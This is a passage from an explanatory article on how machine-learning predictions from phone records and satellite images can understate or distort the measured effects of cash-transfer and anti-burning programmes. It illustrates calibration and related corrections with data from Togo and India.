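A programme may also change the outcome without changing the signal. For example, a family that uses its payments to eat better may make the same phone calls as before. If predictions rise by only c for each point the programme adds to the outcome, the calibrated estimate is c / k times the true effect, which is zero when c is zero.

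The Togo trial illustrates the first problem. Novissi paid people through mobile money, and mobile money use is also an important predictor of wealth. When Aiken and colleagues included mobile money records, a model could identify recipients almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998. A poverty model using these records might have shown a large gain even if recipients were no better off, so the researchers left the records out of the main analysis.

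Even without those records, recipients used their phones on slightly more days and contacted slightly more people. The model trained before the payments predicted a small but statistically significant fall in their proxy means test score, equivalent to 0.7 cents of consumption a day, presumably because some of the new phone habits had been more common among poorer people when the model was trained. The survey showed a change of +0.2 cents, with a margin of error of about 2.4 cents either way. If k is close to the model's R² of 0.14, calibration would increase the predicted loss to about 5 cents, well outside the survey's margin of error.

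The result for food security is harder to interpret, because shrinkage alone could explain it. If the researchers measured the predictions in standard deviations, as the size of their standard errors suggests, k equals the correlation between predicted and measured food security, which was about 0.09 for the model trained after the payments. A true effect of 0.064 would then appear as 0.006, close to the actual estimate of 0.005. Dividing that estimate by k gives 0.056, which is close to the survey result, but the margin of error runs from about −0.23 to 0.34. The phone records are therefore compatible with a large gain, a large loss or no effect, and they can't show whether the payments affected phone habits in the way calibration assumes.

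### Treating the image as a result of the outcome

Rambachan and colleagues propose a method that makes these assumptions explicit and partly testable. They start from the fact that burning a field changes its satellite image, while the image has no effect on the field. The chance that a burned field looks dark should therefore stay the same when a programme pays farmers not to burn, even though a dark field is then less likely to have been burned because there are fewer burned fields.

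In an invented example, 80 per cent of burned fields and 20 per cent of unburned fields look dark. Half of the fields used for training were burned, so the model learns that a dark field has an 80 per cent chance of having been burned and a light field has a 20 per cent chance. The payments then cut the number of burned fields from 50 to 25 in every 100.

| Per 100 fields | Without payments | With payments |
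|---|---|---|
| Burned | 50 | 25 |
| Dark in the image | 50 | 35 |
| Burned according to the model | 50 | 41 |

The model shows a reduction of 9 fields instead of 25, because it still assumes that 80 per cent of dark fields were burned, when the true figure is now 57 per cent. The alternative is to divide the effect on the image by the difference that burning makes to an image:

(35% − 50%) / (80% − 20%) = −25 percentage points.

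The first difference comes from the trial, which needs no outcome data. The second comes from a separate sample in which surveyors recorded whether each field was burned. With a yes-or-no outcome and no other variables, the method is equivalent to linear calibration. The general method does not require a linear relationship and allows for differences between groups.

Rambachan and colleagues also explain when two other corrections fail. Prediction-powered inference can be biased if the new labels come from outside the trial, where the difference between treated and untreated people may not be the same. Multiple imputation, which Proctor and colleagues recommend, fills in each missing outcome several times with values that are plausible given the image, then averages the results. It greatly reduced bias in their tests. But if analysts use a sample without the programme to learn which values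 are plausible, they repeat the mistake in the example, where the meaning of a dark field changed.

The division requires burned fields to look the same in the trial and in the separate sample, so images from another season may not be suitable. If the separate sample contains no treated fields, it also requires that the payments affect the image only through burning. If farmers who stop burning plough the straw into the soil instead, and this also darkens the field, the estimated effect will be too small. Measuring ploughing as a second outcome could solve this.

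Analysts can test these conditions by repeating the calculation with different features of the image. If one infrared band implies a reduction of 25 percentage points and another a reduction of 5, at least one condition has probably failed. This test can miss a problem that distorts all the features in the same proportion. Analysts can also check how well the image distinguishes burned fields from unburned ones. If 51 per cent of burned fields and 49 per cent of unburned ones looked dark, the calculation would divide by 2 percentage points, which would multiply any error in the trial's estimate by 50. The phone records in Togo had this problem when used to predict food security.

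In data from an Indian anti-poverty programme, the method gave results close to those from the trial's own outcome data, without using that data. The researchers also applied it to a trial that paid Indian farmers not to burn their fields. Their analysis suggests that comparing average predictions understated the effect of the payments by 47 per cent, so the true reduction in burning would be nearly twice that estimate. The trial had no complete ground measurements to confirm this, because surveyors could not time their spot checks to the short period between harvest and ploughing.
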